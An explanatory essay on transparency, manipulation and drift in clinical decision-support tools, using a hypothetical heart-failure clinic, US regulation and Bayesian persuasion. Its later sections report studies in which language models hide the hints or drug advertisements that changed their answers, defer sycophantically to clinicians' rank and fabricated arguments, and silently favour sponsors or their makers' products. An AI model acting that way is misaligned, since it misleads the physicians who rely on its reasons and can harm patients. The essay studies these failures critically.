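# How far transparency about assumptions and reasoning can prevent manipulation and gradual harm in decision-support systems

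## What transparency is meant to protect against

A decision-support system is software that advises, scores or alerts a person who keeps the authority to decide. Meyer's *Doing AI* (2024), an overview of the human choices behind such software, mentions uses in bail decisions, child welfare, breast-cancer diagnosis and investment. Transparency here means telling users or overseers the system's premises, reasons, interests or limits. The premises are the assumptions its advice depends on, about data, aims, population or method. Advocates of transparency hope it will guard against manipulation of the person who decides and against gradual harm, which is damage that builds up through steps each too small to attract attention.

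Meyer argues that the output of a formula still depends on human judgement, exercised through a series of largely unspecified decisions. People choose which tasks deserve software, which data to use and how to prepare them, and what to do with the result. Each choice adds an assumption. A person who reads the resulting score sees few of these assumptions, and the score can look objective.

Suppose a hospital runs a follow-up clinic for heart failure, with 200 referrals a month and 40 places. Software scores each referred patient from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A physician decides who gets a place and may depart from the ranking. The software depends on four assumptions that no one could learn from a score alone. One is about data, that the records show diagnoses and past admissions correctly. Another is about aims, that the clinic should first treat the patients whose risk of an emergency admission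 within a year would fall most. The developers also assumed that this year's patients resemble those whose records they used, and that a weighted sum of age, diagnoses, laboratory values and earlier admissions predicts the benefit well enough.

### Three sources of harm

The ranking can go wrong because somebody who controls the tool has an aim that the physician does not know about. For example, a maker of cardiac implants might pay the vendor to raise the weights of the laboratory values that identify candidates for an implant. In a similar real case, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic health records software, admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid company. According to the US Department of Justice's 2020 press release *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion solicited nearly $1 million to create an alert that would cause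 doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the drug company's marketing department funded the payment and helped design the alert. The government also alleged that drug companies had selected the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them to a doctor and in some cases drafted the wording. Those civil claims were settled without a finding of liability.

A system can have a hidden aim that nobody planned. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that a system can learn manipulative behaviour when its training data contain such behaviour, or when its training rewards approval, clicks or viewing time. They define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. For example, if the hospital's vendor retrained the tool to maximise how often physicians accept its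 list, any display that discouraged disagreement would be rewarded, even though no one had asked for it. Carroll and colleagues also stress that the existence of an incentive does not show that the system acts on it.

An outsider can do damage even when the vendor and the hospital behave honestly. For example, a referring practice learns that a code for chronic kidney disease adds ten points and begins to enter it for borderline patients. This is gaming, which means changing what a system measures without changing what the measurement stands for. The patients are no sicker than before, but places move to that practice. A full and accurate account of the vendor's finances would not help here.

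Gradual change can cause harm that nobody intends. The hospital's patients grow older, a laboratory replaces a test, a new drug lowers emergency admissions for one group, and each quarter the list fits the patients slightly worse. Input drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, compared with the data it was built for. Goal drift is a change in the goal a system serves, compared with the one it was assigned. If staff adjust the weights every winter to keep beds free, for example, the tool may end up ranking patients for the convenience of the wards. Because of such changes, a description of the tool that was true on its first day can become false even if nobody edits it. Detecting either kind of drift requires a baseline, which is the reference data or behaviour used for comparison, and an alarm threshold, which is the size of measured change at which a monitor raises a flag.

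### Manipulation and honest argument

Steering is moving a person's decision towards an option that someone else has chosen, whether or not the means are honest. Manipulation is steering that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or hiding an aim they would want to know. This is a working definition, since philosophers disagree on how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery or as pressure short of coercion. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Others hold that the word covers a cluster of features and has no necessary and sufficient conditions.

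Writers on technology have mostly treated manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as covert influence on a person's decision-making that targets and exploits its vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasises objectives hidden from the user, and cites experiments in which conversational agents with such objectives steered people towards harmful choices. This account has difficulty with nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people ordinarily call manipulative even though they hide nothing.

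How far transparency can protect against manipulation depends on whether manipulation has to be hidden. If it does, then a disclosure that the physician really takes in ends the manipulation by definition. If open pressure counts too, disclosure may leave it in place. Suppose the hospital's screen turns red, and an email goes to the head of department, whenever a physician departs from the list. The hospital could document the whole arrangement, and the physician would still feel pressure to follow the list.

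Philosophers also disagree about whether honest argument for an undisclosed aim counts as manipulation. In an influential 1995 account, Claudia Mills argues that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, replies that a manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and a good reason sometimes works best. In one of his cases, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends the interval earning her trust with sensible advice and sound arguments, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. She has believed nothing false on any matter they discussed and has acted on good reasons, but Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating her. In a second case, a candidate who cares only about greenhouse gases argues persuasively for whatever other policies the polls favour, wins, and then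 turns to the unpopular emissions policy she wanted all along.

Someone who thinks that manipulation must leave a fault in the target's mind can answer that the voters are wrong about what the candidate supports. This answer preserves the account only if a belief about the adviser matters as much as a belief about the subject. That seems right for advice on treatment. A physician judges a recommendation partly by its source, and she gives a true reason ("two emergency admissions last year") less weight once she learns that an implant maker chose which reasons the screen would show. The working definition therefore counts an honest argument as manipulative when it serves a concealed aim that the listener would want to know about.

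Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader with no ulterior aim. She sincerely believes her conclusion and argues for it truthfully, but deliberately withholds a true fact because she fears it would mislead her listener. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it generally wrong because it fails his "sunlight test": it works only without the listener's understanding and consent. The objection is weaker when the listener has compelling reason to expect a one-sided case, as from a salesperson or a politician, because he can discount what he hears and look elsewhere. Breakey also does not object to leaving things out for lack of time or space. But any explanation on a hospital screen omits most of what went into the score, and the reader cannot tell from the screen whether something was left out to save space or to steer the decision.

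European law distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion partly by disclosure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), summarising the guidelines on the prohibitions, reports that lawful persuasion may appeal to reason and emotion but "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". The ban does not in principle cover systems that are not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so it might well not apply to a slight bias in a ranking.

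### What to disclose, and to whom

A vendor that discloses its premises might tell the hospital that "benefit" means fewer emergency admissions, so a physician who cares more about survival or breathlessness can object. Disclosure of reasoning explains a single case, for example, that this patient ranks ninth because of two admissions and worsening kidney function. It helps only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names what actually produced the output. Disclosure of interests covers who paid for the tool and who gains from its advice. Disclosure of change over time means reporting, perhaps each quarter, how far patients, scores and weights have moved from the baseline. One kind of disclosure cannot replace another, because the vendor could truthfully publish every weight in the formula and still leave out the implant maker's funding.

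Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. *A Covenant with Transparency*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, distinguishes the modelers who build a system, the clients who commission it, the users, and the people its advice affects. In the hospital, the physician is the user and can depart from the list for one patient. The patient, whom the advice affects, may be the only person in the building who knows that his record omits an admission to another hospital, but he cannot see how the tool treats other people. Auditors can compare thousands of rankings and read contracts that the vendor would never show on a screen. Publication lets journalists, researchers and rival vendors examine the tool too, but it also shows the referring practice which code is worth ten points.

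The Practice Fusion agreement required the company to put documents about its unlawful conduct on a public website. Prosecutors evidently did not think disclosure alone would be enough, because the agreement also required an independent oversight organisation to review and approve any sponsored alert before the company could use it.

### The case for transparency

*A Covenant with Transparency* gives the advocates' argument through a hypothetical fund manager called Rosemary. She has ten years' experience and expects a long fall in the stock market, but her company's expert system recommends raising the pension fund's holdings in stocks to 90 per cent. She cannot see the system's reasoning, so she cannot tell whether it is better than hers, worse, or the result of a malfunction. She is responsible for the decision but cannot make an informed one. She may lose her job if she overrides a correct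 recommendation, while following a wrong one would reduce pensioners' income and make her look incompetent.

The article proposes that modelers document a model in plain language, make its assumptions about reality and values explicit and testable, and let users inspect its parts. Rosemary could then compare the system's model of the market with her own and find a factor missing from either. She could also discover that the system weighs extreme risk differently than she does. The argument from correction depends on this disclosure because people cannot contest a premise they do not know about. The physician, for example, cannot say that fewer admissions is the wrong measure of "benefit" without knowing that the system uses it.

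Another argument for transparency concerns accountability. R. O. Mason, an earlier writer on the ethics of models, held that modelers should be faithful to reality and to their clients' values. Without transparency, the article argues, users have to trust that modelers do this, and power stays with those who design the models. The article rejects teaching the public about computers as a substitute, because that puts the burden on people who may have neither the inclination nor the ability to do a modeler's job. It also warns against mistaking ease of use for transparency, because a friendlier screen may leave users knowing less about the model behind it.

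Breakey's sunlight test suggests a further argument, that transparency can deter manipulation. Some influence is worth buying only while it stays hidden. An opioid alert that named the marketing department that had paid for it would have been worth much less to the sponsor, and perhaps nobody would have ordered it. These are good arguments about what disclosure makes possible, but Rosemary is a thought experiment, and how often real users find the wrong premise and do something about it is an empirical question.

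### The chain of conditions

To stop a harm that is already under way, a disclosure must at least be true, and someone must notice it. Users may miss a warning because they never open the tool that contains it. Meyer cites a review in which practitioners used clinical decision support in only 34.2 per cent of the events where they could have.

Users must then understand the system's output. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024), written for the French data protection authority's innovation laboratory, divides this work into making sense of an output and judging whether it is sound. A physician may know that a score of 71 out of 100 is high but be unable to judge whether it is right without redoing the calculation. Barot reports a 1999 study in which decision-makers who received marketing forecasts as bare scores or percentages tended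 to ignore the reliable ones or make them worse by adjusting them.

Next, someone has to act in time. Even after reading the documentation, Rosemary would still have an incentive to comply, because she alone would be responsible for an override that went wrong. One way to relieve individuals of that responsibility is a pre-agreed trigger, a rule that a given warning leads to a given action. Finally, the protection has to keep working against an adaptive adversary, someone who learns how a safeguard works and changes their behaviour in response. When the hospital starts to check kidney codes, the referring practice may switch to lung disease codes.

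The probability that all of this happens is a product in which each factor is conditional on the ones before it:

Transparency prevents harm only if the disclosed information is true and people notice it, understand it, and act on it in time. The protection must also continue to work after people or systems adapt to it. The probability of preventing harm is the product of the probabilities of these five conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones are met, so a low probability for any one of them limits the total.

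The numbers below are invented and purely illustrative.

| Condition | Probability, given the conditions above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is true | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Someone notices it | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| They understand it | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| They act in time | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| The protection survives adaptation | 0.7 | 0.15 |

Every probability in the middle column is at least 0.5, but their product is only about 0.15. For the whole chain to reach 0.9, each link would need a probability of about 0.98. Improving some links also helps more than improving others. Making every vendor disclosure true would raise the overall probability only from 0.15 to 0.17, while a hospital that always acted in time would double it to 0.30.

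The calculation depends on the kind of harm. Slow change has no adversary behind it, so the last factor becomes 1 and the product stays at 0.22. If three reviewers each had an independent 0.24 chance of noticing, understanding and acting, the chance that at least one did so would be 0.56, and the total against an adversary would rise to 0.35. Hiring more reviewers could never raise it above 0.63, because a false disclosure misleads all of them and an adversary who adapts gets past all of them. The calculation leaves out deterrence, which works before any harm begins. A vendor who expects publication may refuse the implant maker's money, even if no reader would ever have noticed anything. But this depends on the vendor's guess about whether readers will notice, understand and act, so deterrence will be weak where he expects nobody to read what he files.

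## Disclosed assumptions and whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A vendor could meet a demand for transparency by writing that its tool "assumes accurate input data". The hospital could not use that sentence, because it does not specify which data matter, how accurate they have to be, or how anyone would discover an error. A usable statement covers one premise and gives the evidence for it, the conditions in which it holds, an observation that would show it to be false, and the person who has to look for that observation. Here is such an entry for the heart failure tool, with invented figures.

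| Part of the entry | Entry for the hospital tool |
|---|---|
| Premise | The hospital's records show every emergency admission that a referred patient has had in the past 12 months. |
| Evidence | In January the data manager compared the records of 400 patients with insurance claims. The records were complete for 388 of them (97 per cent). |
| Range | Patients who have lived in the city for at least a year. Among 50 people who had moved there more recently, only 35 had complete records (70 per cent). |
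| What would show it false | In a new sample of 100 long-standing residents, more than six records lack an admission that appears in the claims. |
| Who checks | The clinic's data manager, who does not work for the vendor, every quarter. She reports to the head of cardiology. |

The physician can use the range at once. Suppose the tool adds 12 points for every emergency admission, and a man who moved to the city in spring had two admissions in his old town. His record omits them, so he gets 47 points instead of 71 and probably loses his place at the clinic. A physician who has read the entry knows to ask newcomers about other hospitals. By stating what would show the premise false, the vendor also commits to a definition of failure before any dispute. Someone outside the vendor should check whether the premise has failed, because the vendor would rather find nothing wrong.

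Entries like this take work to write, and a tool with 60 inputs may depend on hundreds of premises. Listing them all would also bury the important ones, so somebody has to decide which to include.

### Three existing ways to disclose a basis

Intelligence analysts make that choice with a procedure called the key assumptions check. As the US government's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes it, analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise it depends on, including unstated ones. They ask why each premise must be true and whether it would still be true under other conditions. They keep the premises the conclusion needs and ask what information would undermine them. The primer applies the check to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, when much of the search relied on the belief that a lone white man was driving a white van. The attackers were two black males, one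 of them 17 years old, in a blue car.

For the hospital tool, the check would flag the assumption that admission records are complete, because one missing admission changes a patient's score by 12 points. It would not flag the assumption that every date of birth is exact to the day. But the people who write the analysis run the check themselves, and they do not have to show anyone the result.

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software for electronic health records. Under new criteria in its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024), developers had to supply a fixed list of facts, called source attributes, about "decision support interventions", ONC's term for tools such as alerts and risk scores. Healthcare Dive summarised these facts as the tool's value, how to use it, its known risks or inappropriate uses, and how the developer maintains it. For predictive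 tools the list had 31 items, including who funded the development and how relevant the training data were to the place of use. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty covered tools that developers supplied as part of certified software.

A fixed list of 31 items lets a hospital compare two products line by line, and the item on funding covers the kind of sponsorship behind Practice Fusion's opioid alert. However, developers filled in the list themselves. They also did not have to say what observation would refute each assumption, so a hospital could read the whole list and still not know when to reject an assumption.

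The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must enable health professionals to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. In 2022 guidance, the FDA advised developers to describe the inputs, logic and supporting data in plain language, and to point out when a patient's data are missing or unusual. Developers have a motive to comply, because software that meets every condition is exempt from device regulation. Software that gave only a score of 71 would fail the review condition. But software can meet it as long as the physician could review the basis, even if 200 referrals a month leave her no time to do so.

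### The US rules in 2026

ONC has since abolished its list. In December 2025 it proposed a further rule, HTI-5, which would cut back the certification programme and "fully remove" what the agency called the AI "model card" requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion unchanged. Its letter was one of more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

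ONC abandoned much of the rest of its plan, removing 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had wanted to remove. But the final rule, published on 28 October 2026 and effective from 28 December, dropped every source attribute. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), this applies both to predictive tools and to those based on published evidence, and developers of predictive tools no longer have to meet the rule's risk-management requirements. The rule also removed a requirement for annual review, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

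A hospital can still demand the same facts in its purchase contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises developers to check their obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination laws. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to insist on such a clause, but a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's terms.

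ONC's argument about utility deserves some weight, since a disclosure can't protect anyone if nobody opens it. But the duty had applied only since the end of 2024, so ONC proposed to drop it after about a year. A lack of evidence after one year is a poor reason to conclude that the list did not work. It would have been better to measure how often clinicians looked at it.

The FDA's test, that a physician must be able to review the basis for a recommendation, remains because it is in the statute. Before it revised its guidance in January 2026, the agency also expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now says that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

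Research on whether assumption checks improve judgement does not settle the matter either. The closest good experiment tested a related technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with each possible explanation. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability task to analysts who had just taken a course in the technique and to colleagues who had not. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Combining the estimates of several analysts improved accuracy substantially. The experiment did not test the key assumptions check itself, and a written list of premises might help a reader contest the conclusion even if it does not improve the analyst's own judgement. Still, the result is a reason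 not to assume that a careful procedure produces accurate judgement.

### Reasons that are true but are not the cause

Disclosed assumptions describe a decision-support tool in general. A physician using the tool also reads a reason for each patient's score. That reason can be true of the patient but unfaithful, meaning that something else produced the score.

If people can read the rule, they can check by hand whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Suppose the hospital's tool is a weighted sum, and a patient's 71 points consist of 24 for two admissions, 10 for kidney disease, 15 for age and 22 for laboratory values. The explanation is then the calculation itself. If a clerk deletes one admission, the score falls to 59 and the printed reason changes with it. But the sum does not show why laboratory values earn 22 points rather than fewer.

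Suppose the vendor replaces the sum with a neural network that has millions of weights, and adds a second program to write a reason for each score. The second program receives the patient's file and the score of 71, and writes "two emergency admissions and worsening kidney function". Both facts are in the file, and a cardiologist would accept them as a good reason. But the network may have produced the high score because the referral came from a practice whose patients did well in the training data. In that case the stated reason omits the real cause, and the physician cannot tell this from the screen.

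Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argued that explanations of this kind must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be that model, and nobody would need the original. She also held that readable models are often just as accurate on data made up of meaningful, structured variables. Her advice to use them suits the clinic's ranking, which uses a few dozen numbers. It helps less with a language model that reads a whole case history and writes its advice in prose, because nobody has a readable rule that does the same job.

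### Testing a reason by changing one input

Researchers can test a stated reason without understanding how the model works internally. They run the same case twice with one input changed, and check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reason mentions that input. If the answer changes, the reason is faithful on that point if it mentions the input, and leaves out a cause if it doesn't. A stated reason can also fail by citing an input that makes no difference when researchers remove it. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so researchers need many runs to separate the effect of the input from chance.

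Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied this test to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the question came with a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In another, the answer appeared in the question's metadata. They then looked only at the cases in which the hint had moved the model to the hinted answer:

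faithfulness rate = (answers that switched to the hint and acknowledge it) ÷ (all answers that switched to the hint)

They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, and it was lower on harder questions. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so the models were not leaving out the hint to save space. When the researchers trained a model further to answer correctly, the rate rose at first and then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

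These results come from models of early 2025, and hints in exam questions are artificial. A model may also follow a hint in a way that its written steps could never record, just as a person may not know why an answer feels right. Even then, someone reading the explanation would not learn that the hint influenced the answer. Researchers have also reported that the written reasoning of some newer models is becoming harder for people to read, which makes such checks more difficult.

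### Drug advertisements as a hidden cause

In November 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a test with a more realistic hint in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026), the researchers gave models cases written by physicians, either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same. The study tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 scenarios, using 258,559 queries according to HealthDay (2026).

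When the models had to recommend one of four named drugs, they chose the advertised one in 47.6 per cent of calls, compared with 35.0 per cent without the advertisement in the prompt. In four combinations of model and scenario, the share rose from 0 to 100 per cent. AboutPharma's *IA e farmaci, come la pubblicità nel prompt orienta le raccomandazioni cliniche* cites dapagliflozin for heart failure as one of these cases. The advertisement summarised the product and its approved uses but contained no instruction to choose it.

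The effect varied widely between models. AboutPharma reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose the advertised drug 35.3 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.1 points more often. Among OpenAI's models, the increase ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 18.1 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the drug 8.5 points more often, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 3.6 points less often. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted its susceptibility in any simple way, so a hospital cannot assume that buying the newest model solves the problem.

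The researchers did not find that advertising made the models more likely to recommend bad medicine. The models endorsed an advertised supplement without scientific support in 1.6 per cent of cases, against 2.2 per cent without the advertisement. Where the advertised drug was a poor or unsafe choice, agreement with clinical guidelines was 95.6 per cent with the advertisement and 94.1 per cent without it. The researchers did not study whether physicians changed their prescriptions, or the effects on patients or costs. They inserted the advertisements themselves, so the results show what could happen in a product that carries advertising, not how often it happens now.

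Most of the shifts were therefore from one acceptable drug to another, which makes the advertisement's influence hard to detect. A physician who independently reviews the basis of such a recommendation, as the FDA's test envisages, would find an appropriate drug and sound reasons for it, but she would not learn that the model would have recommended a different drug without the advertisement. An evaluation that scores answers against guidelines would miss the influence for the same reason. A hospital might still care, since one acceptable drug can cost far more than another.

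In a further experiment, three of the models explained their choices in free text. Answers that recommended the advertised drug repeated 52.7 per cent of the advertisement's claims, compared with 19.4 per cent in other answers. Some of that gap would exist even if the advertisement had no influence, because anyone who recommends a drug will list its merits, as the advertisement does. Only 29.9 per cent of answers disclosed the advertisement. The rate was 56.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 28.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.2 per cent for GPT-4.1.

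Comparing these figures with the 25 and 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues measured does not show that little has changed since 2025, because the rates have different denominators. According to AboutPharma, the 29.9 per cent is a share of all the free-text answers the models wrote after an advertisement, including those it did not affect. An answer that would have been the same without the advertisement has no influence to disclose. But an answer may also mention an advertisement without saying that it had any influence.

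With the advertisement, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the promoted drug 32.1 percentage points more often, and 28.7 per cent of its free-text answers disclosed the advertisement. If the shift was equally large in free text, then as a rough minimum, three answers in a hundred changed because of the advertisement and did not mention it. The real number is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that disclosures appeared only in answers that the advertisement had changed, which is very unlikely.

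Some evidence suggests that users can protect themselves. *Ad-verse Effects*, by Omar and colleagues, left the user's request unchanged. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and added a counter-request from the user of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two). This removed the effect of sponsorship on every model except when the sponsored product was harmful, which is when protection matters most. The remedy also depends on the user suspecting sponsorship.

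Evidence from outside medicine suggests that commercial bias can occur without advertising. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes a code-generation study in which seven models systematically preferred certain providers and sometimes silently replaced a service the user had specified. In another study, models ranked products affiliated with their maker about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified. For consumer health, the review found only two studies on commercial structure or repeated brand selection, and neither demonstrated systematic steering.

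### When the clinician's own opinion is the input

Physicians often tell a language model what they already think about a case, and that opinion can change the model's answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this on 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. The researchers then presented the same case with a clinician's reasoning and told the model to conduct its own analysis.

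Despite that instruction, the models' lists moved towards the clinician's. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8 to 93.5 per cent, and for recommended next steps it rose from 20.3 to 53.8 per cent. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, meaning that a model adopts more of a clinician's suggestions than it would have produced alone. They point out that a clinician may find this hard to detect because her own ideas come back looking like independent reasoning.

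A physician can become overconfident when a model agrees with her. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 64 per cent of cases and both wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree, the answer is right with probability 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 94 per cent. If the model merely repeats her view, the probability stays at 80 per cent, but she would feel much more certain if she mistook the agreement for independent confirmation.

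Input from clinicians did more good than harm in this experiment. When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. When the list lacked it, they included it an average of 5.4 points less often. But when the list contained the right answer, a model could improve by copying it, and Lopez and colleagues could not separate copying from better reasoning. The losses also varied widely by model and reasoning setting. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

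The misleading reasoning also included next steps that an inexperienced clinician might plausibly suggest, and independent clinicians rated how much harm each could do. GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent of the potentially fatal steps, GPT-5 at its high setting 25.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting 11.1 per cent. When the researchers ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, the average for potentially fatal steps fell from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent. In three newer models, signalling that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of good input. A hospital could build such a signal into every query, so it would not have to rely on physicians to know when they are wrong.

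In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested what makes a clinician's opinion sway a model. They used 308 exam-style questions and three models, and in one experiment changed only the rank of the person who proposed an answer. When the model and the clinician disagreed, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to a medical student's answer 3.5 per cent of the time and to a specialist's 14.4 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4o that the clinician had been right in all nine earlier cases raised its switching rate from 5.4 to 18.8 per cent, although it never saw those cases.

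A model can reasonably give weight to rank, since specialists are right more often than students, but a faithful explanation would have to mention this so that the physician could correct for it. It is harder to defend how GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 responded when a medical student proposed the correct answer, because they became less accurate than they were alone.

Arguments had more effect than rank. With a valid argument, a medical student corrected 58.0 per cent of GPT-4o's errors, while a specialist who merely stated the right answer corrected 36.4 per cent. But the models often failed to recognise bad arguments, and a fabricated one led them to abandon about 30 per cent of their initially correct answers. When a clinician supplied only an answer, the models' stated confidence did little to indicate which decisions were wrong. GPT-4o's confidence in its wrong and correct decisions differed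 by at most 2.3 points on a scale of 100.

Zhu and colleagues recorded each model's decision, confidence and recommended action, but did not ask for a reason. Their experiment therefore covers the first half of the test, whether the answer changes, but not the second, whether the stated reason changes too. Without the second half, they cannot tell whether a physician would learn that rank had changed the answer.

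False statements can also enter through the patient's file. Digital Health Insights reports that, in a study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, researchers added a single fabricated recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. Girish Nadkarni, a co-author of the study, concludes in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that these systems can still pass on false information, and calls for safeguards that check medical claims before presenting them as fact. Medical knowledge alone is not a sufficient safeguard, since *When helpfulness backfires* found that language models often complied with illogical requests about drugs even when they had the knowledge to identify the flaw.

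What a model discloses about its own limits can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice from 41 models, presented the same cases as questions from clinicians, caregivers and patients. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95 per cent of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66 per cent of answers to clinicians. They stated that they were not qualified to give medical advice in 14 per cent of answers to patients and caregivers, and in 6 per cent of answers to clinicians. Clinicians have less need to be told to see a professional, but the difference in disclaimers is harder to justify, because a model is no better qualified when a clinician asks. If the model's limits are a premise of its advice, clinicians need to know them as much as patients do.

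A hospital could use the same method before it buys a system. Omar and colleagues recommend running cases with and without promotional content, telling users when a system has received advertising, and keeping such material separate from clinical advice. The hospital could also vary the referring practice, the physician's rank or the physician's first opinion, and compare both the answers and the reasons. But it can vary only the inputs it knows about and controls. If a vendor puts a sponsor's instruction in a part of the prompt customers never see, the hospital's comparisons will not reveal it, because it is present in every run. Only the vendor, or an auditor with access to the full prompt, could remove the instruction and see whether the advice changes.

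## How an adviser can steer people with true arguments

An adviser who never says anything false still decides which facts to look for and which to mention, so even a faithful explanation can serve an aim that the listener does not share. Economists have worked out how far such an adviser can sway someone who reasons without error, which depends heavily on what that person knows about the adviser. Three experiments from 2026 add evidence about ordinary people, who do make errors in reasoning.

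### A prosecutor who conceals nothing

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to decide correctly. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, but not which ones. She considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50 per cent likely. Without further evidence, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 of every 100 cases.

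The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic test to order. The law obliges him to report the result in full, and the judge knows how the test works. A perfect test would give him 30 convictions. He does better with a test that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and also for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When this test points to guilt, the judge calculates:

probability of guilt = 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50 per cent

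That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants and acquits the other 40, who are all innocent. No test could produce more convictions if the judge reasons correctly. Her estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30 per cent across the 100 defendants, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50 per cent. She can therefore convict at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent, of them.

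The judge now decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have got the same number right without the test, but her errors would have been 30 wrongful acquittals instead of 30 wrongful convictions. Because she knows the test's design and could always ignore the result, the test cannot make her decisions worse on average by her own standard. But knowing the design did not prevent the prosecutor from steering her, and convictions rose from none to 60, as the prosecutor wanted.

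A sponsor could do the same at the hospital. Suppose 30 of every 100 heart failure patients would benefit from an implant, and the physician refers a patient for one when she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to help. The vendor designs a flag that marks all 30 of these patients and 30 others, and publishes its error rates. A physician who understands these rates will still refer all 60, twice as many as would benefit.

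The judge would do better if she were stricter than she needs to be. If she announced that she would convict only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, and the prosecutor believed her, his best test would point to guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and about three innocent ones. She would then be right about 97 times out of 100. But she would find the rule hard to keep, because she would rather convict a defendant who is 60 per cent likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who expects her to give in will go back to the test that yields 60 convictions.

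### When the judge takes the test to be neutral

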